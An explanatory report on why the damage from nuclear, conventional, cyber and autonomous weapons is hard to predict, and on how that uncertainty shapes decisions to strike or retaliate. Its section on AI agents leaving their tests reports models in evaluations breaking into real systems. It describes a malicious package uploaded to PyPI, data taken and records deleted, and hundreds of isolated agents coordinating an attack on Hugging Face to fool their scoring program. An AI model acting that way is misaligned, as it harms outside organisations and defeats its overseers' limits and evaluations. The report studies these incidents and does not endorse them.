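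Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University and colleagues isolated the effect of the weather by simulating the same nuclear attack under the archived winds of each day of 2021. In their simulations, published in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* in 2023, an 800-kiloton warhead exploded at each of 450 American silos. The researchers followed the fallout for 48 hours, estimated people's exposure over four days, and allowed for the greater protection of large buildings. Simulated deaths averaged 1.4 million and ranged from 340,000 for an attack on 1 July to 4.6 million for one on 2 December.

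That is a thirteenfold difference between two days of the same year. The earlier government studies found that seasonal winds changed the toll by only about a factor of three, probably because averages hide unusual days. Fallout forms plumes, which may hit or miss a city. Suppose half of a region's people live in one city, the rest are spread evenly across the countryside, and a plume covers a tenth of the region. The plume exposes about 5% of the population if it misses the city and about 55% if it hits it.

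Fallout also crosses borders. Across all possible wind directions, Philippe found that more than 300 million people in the United States, Canada and northern Mexico were at some risk of lethal fallout. Most North Americans live where the chance of an outdoor dose above 1 gray is about 1%, which corresponds to the winds on three or four days of the year. A government could not tell its neighbours beforehand which of them an attack would harm.

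China's new silos pose the same problem, with more people downwind. *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (Philippe and Stepanov, 2023) examines strikes on three fields under construction near Yumen, Hami and Ordos. Much of the radioactive material would rise into fast winds that often blow east, towards densely populated areas. Shelter affected the estimated death toll more than the weather did. According to the online magazine Inkstick, the estimates were 4.6 million deaths, give or take 2.1 million, if people could shelter, and 18 million, give or take 9.1 million, if they could not.

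| Attack | Estimated deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1,054 US silos, one megaton each, with extensive civil defence | 800,000 | Pentagon estimate, in Drell and von Hippel |
| US silos, various assumptions | 2 to 20 million | Office of Technology Assessment |
| US silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 2 to 22 million | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 450 US silos, 800 kilotons each, on any day of 2021 | 340,000 to 4.6 million | Scientific American |
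| Three Chinese silo fields, with shelter | 2.5 to 6.7 million | Inkstick |
| Three Chinese silo fields, without shelter | 8.9 to 27.1 million | Inkstick |

Philippe's lower American figures do not show that the older ones were wrong, because Schlesinger's attack involved nearly three times the total explosive power of Philippe's. Philippe's totals also leave out the immediate effects of the explosions and any later cancers.

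### Could small, accurate weapons spare civilians?

An attacker that could destroy silos without letting the fireballs touch the ground would avoid most of these deaths. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) argues that accurate missiles have made this possible. Under the cube-root rule, a warhead that explodes half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield to produce the same pressure there. The lower yield makes a smaller fireball, which can stay clear of the ground even when the explosion is low enough to break open the silo.

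Lieber and Press expect such an attack to produce almost no fallout and far fewer deaths. They think Cold War analysts learned to equate nuclear use with mass slaughter and have not noticed that the link has weakened. They cite North Korea as a country whose nuclear balance with the United States is nothing like the old superpower stand-off. Fallout matters a great deal there because South Korea, an American ally, borders it.

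The basic physics is sound, but the low death toll depends on several assumptions, including that weapons are as accurate in war as in tests. Lieber and Press themselves warn that jamming, air defences and bad weather can all spoil a weapon's aim, which they use to explain why conventional bombs cannot replace nuclear ones. The most powerful conventional bomb releases the energy of 3 to 5 tons of TNT and must hit a hardened target directly, while the weakest American nuclear weapon releases about 300 tons and allows a near miss. By the cube-root rule, the nuclear weapon's blast reaches about four or five times as far. But the blast of a 100-kiloton warhead reaches about seven times as far as that, so an attacker that chooses the smallest weapons to spare civilians gives up much of its margin for error.

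Low-yield weapons are also not suitable for every target. If an attacker doesn't know exactly where a mobile launcher is, the obvious way to compensate is to use a larger explosion. Some command bunkers are too deep for a small air burst to destroy. Submarines in port may be close to a city. Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary accordingly limits the claim about low-yield weapons to "some cases".

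Fallout depends on the height of the burst as much as on the size of the bomb, so a low yield does not by itself prevent it. The Nautilus Institute's *Potential Use of Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons in a Korean Context* finds traditional battlefield use unlikely for states without an advanced military, because the fallout might harm their own land or troops.

The estimate also covers only the attacker's weapons. If the strike missed a few launchers, retaliation against cities could kill more people than the careful choice of warheads had saved. The claim is most believable for a successful attack on a few fixed targets in open country. An attack on a whole arsenal would probably need larger warheads for some targets, and a few bursts at ground level would make the damage depend on wind again.

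### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a surge of energy that can damage electrical equipment. The pulse from a burst high above the atmosphere reaches everything within line of sight. For an explosion 400 km up, that is a circle about 2,200 km in radius. In July 1962 an American test at roughly that height, Starfish Prime, put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

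That test is one of very few, and it took place before power grids and hospitals depended on microchips. Engineers can estimate the strength of the pulse over a given place much better than they can predict which equipment will fail, or whether one failure will bring down the rest of the grid. Most deaths would result from the loss of water, refrigeration and medical care, so the death toll would depend heavily on how long repairs took.

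### Would the smoke cool the planet?

In the early 1980s, a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause freezing temperatures in summer, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, replied that the uncertainties were too large to know whether this would happen. Later studies in that decade predicted less cooling than the most extreme forecasts, but still found that the cooling from a superpower war would be catastrophic.

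The damage depends heavily on how high the smoke rises. Rain and other processes remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. Soot also absorbs sunlight, which warms the surrounding air and lifts the soot higher.

In 2007, university scientists returned to the question of how nuclear war would affect the climate, using better climate models and assuming smaller arsenals. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that they found a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last Ice Age. They also modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found harmful cooling worldwide, though less than a full nuclear winter.

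Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory reached a much milder conclusion in 2018. They modelled the explosions, the spread of the fires and the climate after a regional war, and judged significant global cooling very unlikely. Both sides can agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there, which depends on how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

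Neither body of work has had enough independent testing. Florian Jehn notes in Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* that the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, so outsiders cannot reproduce the result. Jehn also notes that the opposing studies come from a few people and that many use the same simulations. Studies that share a simulation do not independently confirm its results. Published estimates of how readily cities burn range from so low that nuclear winter would be impossible to so high that it would be certain.

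Ross attributes much of the dispute to institutions. Weapons laboratories benefit from policies that nuclear winter would undermine, because an attacker's own harvests would fail and it would destroy itself even without retaliation. People who want disarmament also have reason to welcome alarming results, and Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral. These interests are a good reason to demand the code, but they do not show which side is right about the smoke.

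The National Academies' report did not settle the matter. Its committee ran no simulations of its own, and Congress had excluded fallout from the study. The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling: 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and a single explosion. Some earlier studies had assumed that tens of thousands of warheads would be used, or that a state would fire its whole arsenal. The committee thought a state was more likely to fire about half. SIPRI counts 3,566 warheads deployed by Russia and the United States, and half of that is about 1,780, close to the largest scenario.

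The committee then worked through the chain from the explosions to their effects on people, and found major gaps at every step.

| Step | Main unknowns |
|---|---|
| Use of weapons | Number, targets, weather, time of day and season |
| Fire | Fuel in modern cities, how rubble burns, how far fire spreads |
| Smoke | Amount of black soot, height reached, share washed out by rain |
| Climate | Response of clouds, rainfall and ocean currents |
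| Ecosystems | Effects of sudden cold, dim light and extra ultraviolet radiation |
| Society | Food production, trade, health care, panic and cooperation |

Uncertainty grows with each step in the chain. Suppose each of the six steps could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the final estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 5.5. If all six errors point the same way, it is wrong by a factor of 64. The committee concluded that nobody can yet give precise figures for the environmental and social effects of any particular nuclear war, but it still expects serious harm to the climate, crops and health.

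### From cooling to famine

Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used models of climate, crops and food supplies to estimate how many people might starve after a nuclear war. According to Jehn's summary, they argued that famine could kill more people than the weapons. The result assumes that international food trade stops completely and that people adapt very little.

Jehn contrasts this with a 2024 study in which Morgan Rivers and colleagues assumed continued trade, food aid and rapid changes in what people grow and eat. They concluded that the world could prevent many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths. The two studies suggest that political choices could matter as much as temperature. But the studies describe opposite extremes, and there is little research on what would make either more likely.

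The optimistic case depends on governments cooperating just after the worst war in history. Jehn points to the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008 as a much smaller example of export bans spreading from one country to another. In newer trade modelling, even a smaller nuclear war causes severe disruption. The pessimistic case probably goes too far the other way, since governments facing food shortages would have strong reasons to change crops and trade with neighbours. Jehn wrote the review with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which promotes emergency foods such as seaweed and so has some interest in showing that adaptation could work.

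The crop forecasts rely on models built for ordinary sunlight, which nobody has adjusted for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Researchers at the alliance and Pennsylvania State University are growing plants under such conditions in laboratory chambers, but had not finished when Jehn wrote in February 2026. Shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could also reduce harvests, by as much as 70% in one estimate, and some of this loss would add to the losses from cold.

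The season affects how long people have to adapt. Smoke that arrives in spring threatens that year's northern harvest, but by late autumn most of the grain is already in store. By one estimate that Jehn cites, world food stocks would last about nine months, but not everyone could reach them. Participants at Pugwash's workshop heard that cooling might freeze ports that are normally open all year, so a country could be unable to land food it had bought. Some models shown there projected near-total failure of staple crops in the Nordic region for up to five years.

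### What better models could settle

A good wind forecast, from AI or a conventional weather model, would remove much of the day-to-day uncertainty in a fallout estimate. On a day like 1 July 2021, it would put the estimate at the low end of Philippe's range. A reliable fallout map could also save lives by helping people decide whether to flee. In 1979, the Office of Technology Assessment advised against fleeing, partly because nobody could predict which areas would be safe. But even with a perfect forecast, nobody would know how high the warheads would explode or how many people would reach shelter, and shelter alone changes the Chinese estimate about fourfold.

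Fire is a harder problem for AI because there are few good examples to train it on. Past urban fires burned cities that the National Academies consider poor guides to modern ones, and no modern city has burned after a nuclear explosion. AI might help to map burnable material from aerial images, which would fill a gap that the National Academies identified. It might also help to run a fire model thousands of times with different assumptions. This would show which assumptions affect the results most, but finding out which are true would require new measurements of how buildings and rubble burn.

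The National Academies' main proposal is for several teams to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This would show how much of the nuclear-winter dispute comes from differences between the models and how much from the amount of soot each team assumes.

A United Nations panel is also reviewing the evidence. The General Assembly created the panel of 21 scientists in December 2024, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its remit includes fallout, which the National Academies had to leave out, along with climate, agriculture, health and the economy. The last UN study of this kind appeared in 1988. At least one member, Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, comes from a weapons laboratory, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN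 panel to assess nuclear war impact*. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), and must report to the General Assembly in 2027.

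## Why damage from conventional, cyber and autonomous weapons is hard to confine

A conventional missile produces no fallout and usually destroys no more than a building or two, so its damage is often much easier to predict than a nuclear weapon's. But even with better aim, a missile that works perfectly can still kill the wrong people, malicious software can spread past its target, and an opponent can mistake limited damage for the start of a nuclear attack.

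### Estimating damage before a strike

Before a planned strike, a military needs to know what the target is, how far the weapon's effects will reach and who is likely to be nearby. The reach is the easiest to estimate, because engineers can test a conventional warhead repeatedly. Small errors in its power also matter little, because the blast radius grows with the cube root of the amount of explosive, so doubling the explosive extends the radius by only about 26%.

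It is harder to predict where people will be than what a blast will do. A satellite picture taken at dawn does not show how many people will be in a building at noon. American planners have had help from specialists in civilian harm, who map the area around a target, estimate how many non-combatants are there and suggest less risky ways to attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

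None of this helps if the planners have misidentified the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the United States checks targets chosen long in advance. Intelligence staff build lists over decades, and military lawyers examine them. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

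Suppose planners intend to hit a barracks with four civilians living next door, and estimate that each civilian has a 10% chance of being killed. They expect 0.4 civilian deaths. If there is also a 2% chance that the barracks has become a school, where the missile would kill 100 people, that adds two expected deaths, five times the original estimate. A more accurate missile would protect the neighbours, but it would still hit the school if the planners were wrong about the building.

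### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times and based largely on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Iranian state media put the toll at 168.

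United Nations investigators concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or blast from an attack on the neighbouring military base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, The New York Times (2026) reported. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. One analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

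According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But even older images, from 2018, clearly show the playground. Either the officials had worse images than those available commercially, or they did not recognise what they saw.

AI's role is disputed. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff choose and plan strikes. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff relied on it too much. These staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though nobody has explained why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

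Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people rather than AI for the strike. They thought the site had probably been on a target list for years, and said the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

The two accounts are compatible. People put the site on the list and failed to correct the entry. Fast software may have left less time to notice the error, and some users may have assumed that the software was checking for them. There is no public evidence that an AI system mistook the school for a barracks. Experiments have found automation bias, so the claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven is plausible, but it rests on anonymous officials describing an unpublished inquiry. In October 2026 the Pentagon still called that inquiry ongoing, according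 to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Staff cuts had also shrunk Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. Nobody knows whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence in the strike as a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN investigators went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which would make the strike a war crime. The US government rejects their report and has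 not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were to blame.

The pace of the campaign made some error likely. American and Israeli planners wanted an overwhelming opening, and the attack hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each entry on a list of 1,000 has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. Software could lower that risk by comparing every entry with recent images. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has caught some. But the tool can only check records it has access to, and in 2019 the crucial note went into the wrong system.

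Stale records would also weaken a counterforce strike. If a database lists a school as a base, it may also list an empty garrison as occupied, and the attacker would then destroy the garrison and miss the launchers.

### Code that spreads by itself

A missile with bad coordinates destroys one wrong building, but malicious code that copies itself can damage thousands of organisations its creators have never heard of.

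In June 2017, hackers inserted such code into an update for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many businesses used to file taxes. The code, now known as NotPetya, spread between computers using stolen passwords and flaws in Windows, and made their data unreadable. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not restore the files. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

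The code quickly spread beyond Ukraine because foreign companies had connected their offices there to their networks elsewhere. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million, and the American drug company Merck. It also reached Russia, where the oil company Rosneft reported an attack. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Most of the best-known victims were not involved in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

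People who write self-spreading code would struggle to predict its reach, as a simple model shows. Suppose the code starts on 100 computers and each infected computer infects an average of 0.9 others. The outbreak dies out after about 1,000 infections. If the average is 0.99, it reaches about 10,000. If the average is above one, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable computers. A 10% error in the average can therefore change the damage tenfold or more, and the average depends on passwords and software updates in networks that the code's writers have never seen.

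Code can spread widely without doing much harm. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's Natanz plant, infected many computers in other countries, but its developers wrote it to damage only equipment with a particular configuration. Limiting damage in this way takes detailed knowledge of the target. Even then, the code can cause alarm wherever it spreads, because an engineer who finds unfamiliar code in a power station or command centre cannot tell at once that it is harmless there.

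### AI agents that left their tests

AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a goal, can exceed their limits without copying themselves. Several did so in 2026 during tests of AI models by companies and a government institute. None of the agents was a weapon, and nobody had ordered an attack on the organisations they entered.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which models broke into real systems during fictional exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

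In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database. As with NotPetya, the harm spread through software that its victims had reason to trust. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.

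Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the cases in July, when the company regarded them as closer to operational failures. After further experiments, the company concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and by pursuing the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

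In a larger incident at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, so the details are less certain than the headline figures.

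If each of 1,200 isolated agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking an outsider, one or two would be expected to do so. But once the agents could share what they found, hundreds joined the same attack. A military that tested its agents one at a time could miss this danger.

The comparison with weapons is imperfect, partly because Anthropic's instructions never said which systems were off limits, whereas military orders presumably would. Clearer restrictions might help, because Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task.

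In other respects the tests resembled military use, because the agents were supposed to break into computers and the companies had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent this. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The simulation was unusually tempting because the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Even so, a commander would want a far lower rate before releasing such an agent near a network that also carries nuclear orders.

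The problem extends beyond two companies. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine test.

### Entanglement

A non-nuclear attack is most dangerous where nuclear and conventional forces share equipment, sites, sensors or communications. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that this sharing, called entanglement, could lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended.

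*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, a companion paper by Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), gives examples from the three largest nuclear powers. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear attacks but also help intercept conventional missiles. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space. Some American and Russian ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons, and China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either kind of warhead.

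In a conventional war with the United States, China might attack the satellites that warn of missile launches so that its own missiles could get past American defences in the region. The attack would have no nuclear purpose, but it would also reduce the United States' ability to detect a nuclear attack. American leaders might then conclude that China was preparing to launch one. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning".

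American leaders might feel pressure to act even if they did not expect an immediate nuclear attack. Limiting damage by destroying the opponent's nuclear weapons requires working sensors and communications, so leaders who were losing them might think they had to act now or give up the option. In a later preface, Acton stressed that such an operation would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, because both could still retaliate. However, a president might not know this. Leaders may therefore feel pressure to attack a state's nuclear weapons even when its second-strike capability is intact.

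American attacks could alarm the other side in the same way. The United States might destroy Russian radars to protect its own satellites, or hunt Chinese attack submarines with methods that would also find missile submarines. Acton and colleagues expect underwater drones to make this worse, because a navy can use them more aggressively without risking a crew. A government that fears for its retaliatory forces might disperse its mobile missiles, and its opponent might mistake this for preparations to launch.

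An attacker may also destroy nuclear weapons without knowing it. If a fifth of an opponent's launchers carry nuclear missiles, and the attacker destroys 30 launchers without being able to tell which is which, it destroys six nuclear ones on average. Recognition software could help the attacker spare them if the two types looked slightly different. With 20 nuclear and 80 conventional launchers, software that classified 95% of each type correctly would label only about one nuclear launcher as conventional. But a camera cannot tell whether a DF-26 carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead if the missiles are otherwise identical.

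Cyber operations are also ambiguous, because code that only collects intelligence in a command network can look like code meant to disable the network. A stray AI agent in such a network would be even harder to interpret.

Governments have been slow to separate their nuclear and conventional forces. Separation would be expensive for Russia, and China might not want it because mixing the forces helps to deter American attacks on its conventional missiles. Acton and colleagues add that few people in either country regarded accidental escalation as a serious risk. They think this attitude makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who do not believe in accidents will interpret an ambiguous attack as a deliberate threat.

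The argument is persuasive about how a war could escalate, but it can't be used to estimate how likely escalation is. The United States has never fought the kind of war with Russia or China that Acton describes. Evidence from attacks on nuclear forces is scarce, and the best recent case involves a country with no nuclear weapons.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine's security service spent 18 months smuggling 117 drones into Russia for Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, according to American University (2025). Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the plan covered five bases, but that munitions meant for one, Ukrainka, exploded on the way.

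Early estimates of the damage varied widely. Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft, worth about $7 billion and making up about a third of Russia's long-range strike fleet. Ukrainian analysts who studied the footage counted attacks on 22 to 25 aircraft, according to The Insider. The number destroyed was probably about 12: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Liang (2025) reached that figure in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* using officials' statements and image analysis. Other aircraft were damaged. Drones also landed on the radar domes of two A-50 early-warning aircraft, but the video ended before showing what happened next.

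The Tu-95MS bomber can carry nuclear weapons, and New START counted it as part of Russia's nuclear force. It also fires conventional cruise missiles, and Russia had used its bombers against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy them, but every loss also reduced Russia's retaliatory forces. Ukraine's attack destroyed seven Tu-95MS bombers, about 13% of a fleet estimated at 52 the month before.

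AI seems to have played a supporting role at most. American University describes the drones as remote-controlled, with operators miles away. Alfaro, in *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive*, reports that they also carried AI software for use if they lost their signal, but this is thin evidence, and it does not show that any drone hit an aircraft on its own. The Russians had apparently prepared for such software by laying tyres across the wings of many aircraft. According to The Moscow Times (2025), the chief technology officer of US Central Command has said the tyres were meant to make the aircraft harder for AI to recognise. They did not save the bombers, but they could hardly have fooled a human pilot watching a video feed.

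Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* reports that Russia called the attacks terrorism. Days later, Russia bombarded Kyiv and other cities with missiles and drones in what it called retaliation. It did not use nuclear weapons, although Acton and colleagues had thought Russia might, in extreme circumstances, answer a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces with a limited nuclear strike.

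This is good evidence that a country can lose nuclear-capable aircraft to a conventional attack without responding with nuclear weapons. But the losses did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, because its missile submarines and silos were untouched and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. The White House reportedly did not know about the attack in advance. If Russian leaders had thought the attack was the start of an American campaign, they might have seen the same losses as much more dangerous.

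Russia could also count its losses on the runway. A government that had lost its early-warning satellites could count how many were gone, but it would find it harder to tell whether missiles were already on their way.

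## How uncertainty over damage affects the decisions to strike and to retaliate

A leader who cares only about consequences should launch a first strike only if

*G* > *R* + *H*

*G* is the expected gain, *R* is the expected cost of retaliation, and *H* is the expected collateral harm to the leader's own country, its allies and neutral states. An expected value is an average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The three terms must be in the same unit, and the simplest is lives.

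The gain is the advantage of striking over waiting. It includes whatever the leader hopes to win, plus the harm avoided if the rival would otherwise have attacked first. This second part is close to zero in peacetime but can outweigh everything else in a crisis.

The cost of retaliation is roughly a product:

*R* = *q* × *N* × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *d*) × *h*

The victim has *N* warheads. The strike destroys a share *k* of them, defences stop a share *d* of the rest, and each warhead that arrives kills *h* people in the attacker's country or an allied one. The victim retaliates with probability *q*.

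Collateral harm comes from the attacker's own weapons, for example when fallout drifts over a border or smoke ruins harvests. Leaders may value some lives more than others, and one who cares only about compatriots would ignore most of the victims of a worldwide famine. Civilians in the target country also suffer collateral damage, but *H* excludes them because the attacker may not care about them. A leader who does care about them needs a larger gain to justify the strike.

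### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a state has 600 warheads and is certain to retaliate with whatever survives a first strike. The strike destroys 95% of the warheads, which leaves 30. Defences stop 80% of those, so six get through. If each kills between 0.1 and 1 million people, retaliation kills 0.6 to 6 million.

| Outcome of the strike | Warheads that arrive | Deaths from retaliation |
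|---|---|---|
| As planned | 6 | 0.6 to 6 million |
| Destroys 90% instead of 95% | 12 | 1.2 to 12 million |
| Defences stop 60% instead of 80% | 12 | 1.2 to 12 million |
| Both go wrong | 24 | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Destroys only half | 60 | 6 to 60 million |

An error of five percentage points in the first stage doubles the death toll, because twice as many warheads survive.

A 1% chance that smoke from the attack causes a famine that kills 100 million people would add a million deaths to the expected toll, raising it to between 1.6 and 7 million.

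Whether that much damage is too great to justify a strike depends on the danger of waiting. If the rival's own first strike would kill 80 million people, and avoiding it is the only gain, the leader breaks even at a 2% chance of being attacked if the low damage estimate is right, and at almost 9% if the high one is. Uncertainty about the damage affects the choice only between those two figures, because the leader should wait below 2% and strike above 9% whichever estimate is right.

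A leader who gives more weight to the worst case may choose differently. If the strike goes as planned but the famine happens, as many as 106 million people die, compared with 80 million if the leader waits and the rival attacks. A leader who considered only these worst outcomes would wait even if an attack seemed likely. But if the rival's attack could cause the same famine, the worst result of waiting is 180 million deaths, and the same leader would strike even if an attack seemed very unlikely. Focusing on the worst case therefore discourages a strike only if the worst outcome of striking seems worse than the worst outcome of waiting.

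The chance of being attacked also depends on how much the rival fears attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether such mutual fear could lead two rational players to war. In a simple version, each leader starts with a 1% fear of an unprovoked attack and adds half of the other's estimate, so both end up at 2%. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's estimate, both end up at 10%, and in the example each should then strike, although neither had much reason to at the start.

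### Would the victim retaliate?

The example assumed that the victim would certainly retaliate, but by the time the victim has to choose, deterrence has already failed and retaliation cannot undo the deaths. If the attacker has spared the victim's cities and kept weapons in reserve, firing the 30 surviving warheads could provoke the attacker into destroying those cities. Smoke from the attacker's burning cities might also damage the victim's harvests. Such risks can lead to self-deterrence, which is a state's reluctance to use its own weapons because of the harm that would follow for itself or for others it cares about.

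Uncertainty about collateral damage therefore has two opposite effects on an attacker. In the example, the risk of famine adds one million deaths to the attacker's expected losses. But if the same risk makes the victim half as likely to retaliate, *q* falls from 1 to 0.5 and the expected deaths from retaliation fall from 0.6–6 million to 0.3–3 million. On the high estimate, the attacker's total expected losses are then 4 million deaths, compared with 6 million if there were no risk of famine.

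A large surviving force makes up for some of this doubt. If 300 warheads survived and 60 got through, even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation would mean up to 6 million expected deaths for the attacker. An attacker that has just killed millions of people also cannot rely on the survivors to hold back for the sake of their own harvests, because they may want revenge.

Self-deterrence is harder to overcome when a state threatens nuclear war on behalf of an ally, since it would be risking its own cities to protect another country's. The United States had this problem in West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, the Kennedy administration did not believe it could credibly promise to defend the city with conventional forces alone.

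### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling suggested that a state could threaten to raise the risk of a war that nobody would choose. This is "the threat that leaves something to chance", a chapter title in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his illustration of two climbers, roped together and quarrelling at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can start dancing near the edge, where a slip is possible, until the other gives in.

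An example shows why this threat is easier to believe. Suppose a war would kill 100 million people on each side, and the dispute matters as much to one side as 5 million lives and to the other as 1 million. Neither side would choose the war, but the first should accept up to a 5% risk of it and the second only up to 1%. If a military alert creates a 2% risk, the second side should back down. This is why Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear disputes depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on the balance of power. Russia can still limit American pressure on the issues Russia cares about most, even though the American economy is about 15 times the size of its own.

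After a first strike, the victim's leaders might prefer not to retaliate, but the attacker cannot be sure that they will still be in control. Officers may act without orders or follow earlier orders. The attacker must therefore allow for retaliation even if retaliating would make no sense.

Threatening an opponent with the risk of accidental war works only if the risk is real, because a leader who could remove all danger of an accident would have nothing left to threaten with. If each crisis carries a 2% chance of disaster, 20 crises carry a 33% chance, even if the other side backs down every time. An automated launch system would be an extreme form of the same approach. The idea still attracts strategists, and an article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends it for deterring China from attacking Taiwan.

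The danger of threatening an opponent with a risk of war depends on how easily states enter wars they did not intend. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among security scholars, Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, an assumption that the historian Marc Trachtenberg questioned. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, although they cite cases of unintended escalation. They distinguish between accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or human error causes an act that nobody intended, and inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed its opponent's red line. If Trachtenberg is right, Schelling's threat is safer to make than it seems, but it gives the opponent less reason to back down.

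### The American first-strike study of September 1961

In June 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to accept a new status for West Berlin. President John F. Kennedy had one nuclear war plan, SIOP-62, to use if fighting broke out and went badly. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports the military's estimates from that June of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. The plan would have struck China even if China had stayed out of the war.

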